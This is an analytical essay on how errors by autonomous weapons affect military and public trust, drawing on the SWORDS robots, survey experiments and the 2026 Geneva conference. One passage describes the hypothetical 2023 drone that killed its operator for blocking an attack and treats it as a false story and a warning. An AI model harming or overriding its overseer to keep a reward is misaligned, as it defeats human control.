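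The cases also cannot show whether automated weapons hit their own side more often than people do. As with the Gulf War deaths, calculating an error rate requires the total number of engagements as well as the number of accidents. Nobody has published that total across these weapons. Patriot in 2003 is an exception only because one short war produced 11 American engagements that investigators examined closely. Near misses are even harder to count. The public knows about the one involving a second jet near the Gettysburg because the Navy was already investigating what happened to the first.

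Armies could collect the missing numbers. An automated weapon can record every object it classifies, including those it does not fire on, and analysts can compare that record with the flight plans and position reports of friendly units. They would learn how many friendly aircraft the weapon labelled correctly, how many it labelled as enemies, and how many of those a person saved.

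## How errors change military and public acceptance

After a false engagement, an army has to decide whether to keep using the weapon. Some predict that an early error will set autonomous weapons back by years because soldiers, politicians and voters will stop trusting them. Others predict that an army at war will tolerate the error, as it tolerates other accidents, because it needs the weapon. The few relevant cases suggest that the decision depends largely on whether the army has another way to do the same job and on whose people the weapon hit. In surveys, most people dislike autonomous weapons, but many would choose one if they believed it made fewer mistakes than a human operator.

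### How one error could set a weapon back

Research summarised in *Algorithmic appreciation or aversion* (de Jong, 2020), a Leiden University thesis, suggests that people tend to trust computers too much at first, but may dismiss a system completely after it makes a mistake and rely on their own judgement. They lose far less trust in a person who makes a similar mistake. This reaction to machine error is known as algorithmic aversion, and it can follow automation bias in the same crew. The crew may trust a weapon too much until its first error and too little afterwards.

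The effect is not universal, and some experiments have found no general preference for human answers over computer answers. Ignoring a computer's estimate in a laboratory also has far less serious consequences than switching off a missile battery under attack.

Some of the extra distrust is reasonable. Suppose an army is 90 percent sure that a new drone's software attacks only 1 in 10,000 of the friendly vehicles it meets, but sees a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that makes it attack 1 in 100. Bayes' rule shows how the first 100 encounters with friendly vehicles should change that estimate:

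| First 100 encounters | Chance that the software has the fault |
|---|---|
| No attacks | 4% |
| At least one attack | 88% |

An error raises the estimated chance of a fault far more than a clean run lowers it. It would then take about 420 further encounters without an attack to bring that chance back down to 10 percent. A drone that the army has withdrawn will have no such encounters unless testers arrange them on a range. A withdrawal can therefore last a long time even if the software was good and the error was bad luck.

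When a drone fires on a friendly truck because of a software fault, people have reason to distrust every drone of the same type, since the fault affects them all. A human gunner who made the same mistake would raise doubts about himself, but the army could replace him. Distrust of the drones becomes unreasonable if people still refuse them after engineers have found the fault, corrected it and shown in new trials that the correction works.

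### How a war could absorb an error

An army at war compares a weapon with what would happen without it, so it will accept more false engagements when holding fire could get people killed. Patriot stayed in service after its missiles killed three friendly airmen in 2003, and the Army had few other ways to stop ballistic missiles.

Competition with an enemy can also weaken moral objections to autonomous weapons. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms go away once adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology.

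Errors also attract less attention when losses are already high. Ukrainian soldiers who shoot down their own side's drones say this is reasonable if it keeps them alive. A military can tolerate errors and still respond to them, as the U.S. Army did when it added controls to Patriot after 2003. But a unit that reports a friendly drone as an enemy one learns nothing from the error.

Both predictions could be right about different weapons. An army can easily withdraw a weapon if soldiers or an older system can do its job, but will find it much harder to withdraw its only defence against a missile.

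### The SWORDS robots in Iraq

The best-known setback was that of SWORDS, a small tracked robot armed with a machine gun, though it involved no false engagement. The American company Foster-Miller made the robot. A soldier drove it and fired the gun by remote control, so it was not autonomous. Shay (2010), an Army officer at the Naval War College, writes in *Pandora's Box* that the first three went to Iraq in June 2007, after a 2004 prediction that soldiers might have them within months.

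The SWORDS robots became notorious in April 2008, after Kevin Fahey, who managed the Army's ground combat programmes, told a robotics conference that the gun on one had moved when nobody intended it to. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) presented this as a rebellion. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* added in its headline that the Army had pulled the plug for 10 to 20 years.

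Fahey was actually warning about a future accident. Magnuson reports in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that Fahey said an error might keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for about 10 to 20 years, because "once you've done ...". Fahey also said that the gun had never fired by itself.

Corrections followed within days or weeks. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, a Foster-Miller spokeswoman said there had been three uncommanded movements, all before the robot passed its safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another, and the company had fixed both faults. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. Foster-Miller had an obvious interest in this account, but Fahey himself confirmed that the robots were still in Iraq.

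The SWORDS robots had not rebelled, but Fahey said that "everybody lost confidence" in them, which he blamed on rushed development without thorough engineering. Senior officers were uncomfortable about sending the robots on patrol, so soldiers used them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked why the Army didn't just put the gun on a tripod. He also described a vicious circle in which the Army had not worked out tactics for armed robots and could not do so until it had enough of them to train with.

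The Army had authorised 80 more armed ground robots. Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, written almost a decade after the deployment, reports that none of the 80 had been built and that the American military had no armed ground robots in its inventory. That delay roughly fits Fahey's 10 to 20 years, even though nobody had been hurt. Magnuson traces the mistrust to a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment, when a robot moved without a command.

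The Army was also short of money for the robots before the gun became news. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) quotes an Army spokesman who said in August 2007 that limited funding was holding up the 80 robots. In a later statement in Shay's paper, the Army mentioned both unresolved technical issues and a lack of funding. The loss of confidence may have made the Army less willing to find the money, but it cannot explain the original shortage.

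SWORDS is fairly good evidence that unexplained movement can make officers stop trusting an armed machine, but weaker evidence that the movement alone set the Army back a decade. The Army could easily use ordinary soldiers with machine guns instead, and no combat record showed what it would lose by giving up the robots. The Register compared SWORDS with the V-22 Osprey aircraft, which the military kept even though 30 people died during its testing. Accidents seem to do less damage to a programme that already has strong support.

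Fahey was also warning about a more serious event than the movements his listeners had heard about. SWORDS did not recognise targets, so its faults were mechanical and electrical, and engineers could point to a broken solder joint and repair it. After a false engagement by a neural network, they might have no single faulty part to show commanders, and confidence could take longer to return.

The original story continued to circulate after the correction. *Killing Made Easy*, a later book chapter by Sharkey, gives the moving gun as one explanation for the robots' lack of combat, without mentioning the loose wire or the solder joint. It adds another explanation, attributed to American special forces, who joked that the Taliban would tip the robot over and take its gun. If that was a serious concern, better control of the gun would not have made the robot acceptable.

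### Public opinion and the risk of error

General polls usually find opposition to autonomous weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55 percent of American adults opposed them. Ipsos surveys for Human Rights Watch found that about 61 percent of respondents across several countries did. Campaigners for a ban cite such figures because the Martens Clause, a rule in the law of armed conflict, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

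Researchers dispute whether a general survey question captures the public conscience. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) calls Carpenter's survey path-breaking and builds his own experiments on it. He found that opposition weakened substantially when the weapons offered greater military benefits than the alternatives. Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a majority of Americans in her survey had opposed the weapons, and that even those who were unsure leaned towards caution.

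Horowitz's result is probably the better guide to what people would tolerate in a war, because they would constantly hear about military need. The result does not show that their original objection was insincere, because people can think a weapon is wrong and still prefer using it to losing.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested the effect of errors more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion*. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a hypothetical story about a United Nations force fighting the militant group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp in a village with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly varied each drone's stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked participants which drone the commander should use.

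Only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone when the story included no risks. The table's percentages for the other groups are approximate, converted from the published odds ratios. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where a group's odds are the number who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who did not.

| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
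|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| The same for both drones | About 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 66% |

Support for the autonomous drone rose sharply when it became slightly safer. Making it much safer had no further statistically significant effect, and about a third of participants still preferred a human operator. Those participants may object to machines killing people at all, or may not have believed the figures.

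In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55 percent for an autonomous drone and 37 percent for a remote-controlled one. Those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone, so expected error explains only part of the initial aversion to the autonomous drone.

These estimates also complicate the prediction of a setback. In the experiments that de Jong summarises, people trusted the computer at first and then felt let down. Someone who already expects an autonomous drone to be wrong more than half the time may be less shocked by its first mistake. Trust could fall more among people who had believed a manufacturer's claims, including the officers who bought the weapon.

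Telling participants that officers would be accountable for unlawful civilian deaths did not increase support. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable when the drone was autonomous, but this belief did not predict which drone respondents preferred. Evidence that errors are rare may therefore increase public acceptance more than a promise to punish somebody after an error.

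People give somewhat different reasons in opinion polls. In the polls that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, 66 percent of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, while 42 percent worried about malfunctions. But people can give a moral reason and still change their choice when the number of expected deaths changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the polls of how opinions change, though the polls better show how people explain them.

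The experiment's main limit is that no participant saw the weapon make a mistake. Participants read a risk figure presented as settled, whereas in a real war the army, the enemy and journalists would argue about it. Reports of a real error would also include names and photographs. The experiment shows that beliefs about risk matter, but not how much a single error would change them.

### Newer surveys in other countries

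In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended the research to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers the objection that earlier American experiments had inflated support by using terrorists as targets. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

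*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country.

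Support for military AI across the six uses was strongest among people who thought AI in general benefits society. People who favoured using military force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous system.

People who saw AI as risky supported its military use slightly more than others did, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. The researchers suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as strategically necessary. If so, news of an error might not reduce support even when it makes people more afraid of AI.

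That inference needs care because the survey's questions about risk covered lost jobs, lost control over people's lives, manipulated voters and threats to humanity's existence, but not weapons hitting the wrong people. Someone might want military AI because a rival could use it to dominate the world, and still reject a drone that attacks buses. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

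### What soldiers think

Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public. Active-duty troops opposed them most, even though the weapons could take over dangerous work from soldiers.

One possible reason is that soldiers would have to work beside the weapon and might become its victims. Another is professional pride or ethics. Sharkey quotes Colonel Lee Fetterman, who thought highly of the unarmed robot he had used to search caves in Afghanistan. Fetterman still called it a moral imperative that people, not machines, decide to kill, and a lower error rate would not answer that objection.

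Major Daniel Davis, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, objected for a different reason in 2007. He thought it delusional to expect technology to be able to make such decisions within 12 years or so. Because his doubt was about the machine's abilities, good test results might persuade someone who shares his view. An army that treats both objections as ignorance of the technology will misjudge what training and demonstrations can achieve.

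Carpenter's respondents answered in 2013, when few American soldiers had to fear enemy drones. Troops who face drones every day may judge an automatic gun differently, as the Ukrainian practice of shooting at any drone suggests. They may also accept a gun that attacks drones but oppose one that attacks people. A survey useful to a commander would name the weapon and its targets and ask about the unit that has to stand next to it.

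### Friendly victims and civilian victims

An error against friendly troops hurts the organisation that controls the weapon. Commanders know the victims, and the army needs the victims' comrades to keep fighting, but those comrades may refuse to work near the system. The Air Force restricted Patriot almost immediately after the F/A-18 shootdown. An error against an ally adds diplomatic pressure, since another government can ask for an inquiry or withdraw its aircraft.

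Civilians in enemy territory have no such influence. Russia kept attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia after the deaths there in July 2026. Russia had chosen the stations as targets, so this is not an example of an army accepting a rare mistake, but it does show that civilian deaths need not make an army give up a weapon or a type of target.

Errors against civilians also matter to commanders when an army depends on local goodwill, because a mistaken attack can turn a village against the soldiers stationed there. Shay argued against armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, saying they would make violations of the law more likely, harm the campaign against insurgents and conflict with military ethics.

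The surveys do not show whether the public reacts more strongly to friendly or civilian deaths. In the Boko Haram story, the troops were not at risk and only civilians could be hit by mistake. Jungherr and colleagues described an autonomous system that destroyed "enemy units", and their description did not mention mistakes.

A fair test would describe the same error in six versions, varying the victim (a soldier from the respondent's own country, an allied soldier or a foreign civilian) and whether a person or a machine made the decision. Researchers would ask about support before and after describing the error. They would need about 200 people per version to measure each result to within roughly 7 percentage points. Asking again a few months later would show whether trust recovers.

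Soldiers may have good reason to trust a weapon again after the army adds transponders and exclusion zones. But these measures mainly protect friendly forces, so the soldiers' renewed trust is weak evidence that the weapon has become safe to use around civilians in a town.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

An error can influence people even if it never happened. In 2023 remarks by Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, started a false story that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation. In the story, the drone's task was to destroy enemy air defences, and it killed the operator because he got in its way by ordering it not to attack a target.

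Losey and Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, report that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, called it "a hypothetical thought experiment". In October 2026, an online page from the Belarusian broadcaster CTV.BY still presented the test as real. The page cites The Guardian through the Russian news agency RIA Novosti and adds that nobody was hurt.

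The thought experiment is somewhat useful as a warning. If designers reward software only for destroying targets, anything that prevents an attack, including an order to stop, lowers its score. They should therefore test whether a weapon obeys an order to cancel an attack. But the imagined drone had not mistaken its operator for an enemy, so better target recognition would not have saved him. The story also can't help estimate any real weapon's error rate, because no trial took place.

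In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) argue that people fill the gaps in a vague term such as "autonomous weapon" with imagined futures, which affect policy, investment and public debate. This seems plausible, since the 300 Americans who estimated misidentification risks had no reliable battlefield figures to use. It is unknown how much the story of the operator changed anyone's opinion.

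Unverified stories can also make a weapon look safer, as Ukraine's claim that no civilians died in Crimea might. Evaluators should check reassuring stories the same way they check alarming ones, by asking whether the weapon existed, whether it fired, what it hit, and whether anyone besides its owner or the enemy has examined the evidence.

### When AI companies restrict military use

Companies that supply AI can also limit its use in weapons. Jungherr and colleagues mention a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, over restrictions Anthropic wanted on military uses of its systems. They present it as a conflict between the governance of civilian AI and a state's wish to decide its own security policy.

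Both sides of such disputes have reasonable arguments. A developer may know of weaknesses in its software that a buyer has not discovered, and after a false engagement it may share the blame and lose other customers' trust. A government can answer that elected officials and commanders are responsible for defence, and that it cannot safely depend on a supplier who might forbid a lawful use during a war. The government may also turn to a competitor whose software is less reliable.

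A company that refuses to support autonomous weapons may object to the current error rate or to autonomous killing in general. If the error rate is the problem, the company can state which tests and results would change its mind, and independent testers can check whether the software meets them. An objection in principle would remain even if the software passed. A refusal alone doesn't show how reliable the software is, so an evaluator should ask for the test results behind it.

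### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, according to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026). The states agreed that a group of government experts should develop an international instrument within two years, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the experts will recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol.

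Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict the weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure.

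Supporters of binding rules argue that the technology is developing faster than diplomacy, a point Brazil's ambassador made in Geneva. They also doubt that the weapons can comply with the law or that anyone will be held responsible for their errors. Others say the weapons can react faster, depend less on radio links and put fewer soldiers at risk. Some also expect machines to become better than people at telling civilians from fighters. If that happens, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, but no published false engagement rates yet show that machines are better.

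Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a weakened result. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

The conference took place four months after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but the attack did not produce the consensus needed for a treaty. This only loosely fits the prediction that states will tolerate errors. The disagreement is more than a decade old, the evidence about the drone's software is incomplete, and one attack was unlikely to change the position of states that want to avoid limiting their options. Russia, whose forces launched the drone, also had a say in the outcome.

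The wording the experts choose will determine how much future error rates matter. The ICRC wants binding bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Better software and testing could make a weapon predictable enough to fall outside the first ban. The ban on targeting people would apply however few mistakes the weapon made, so it would be harder to defend if the public came to believe that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers.
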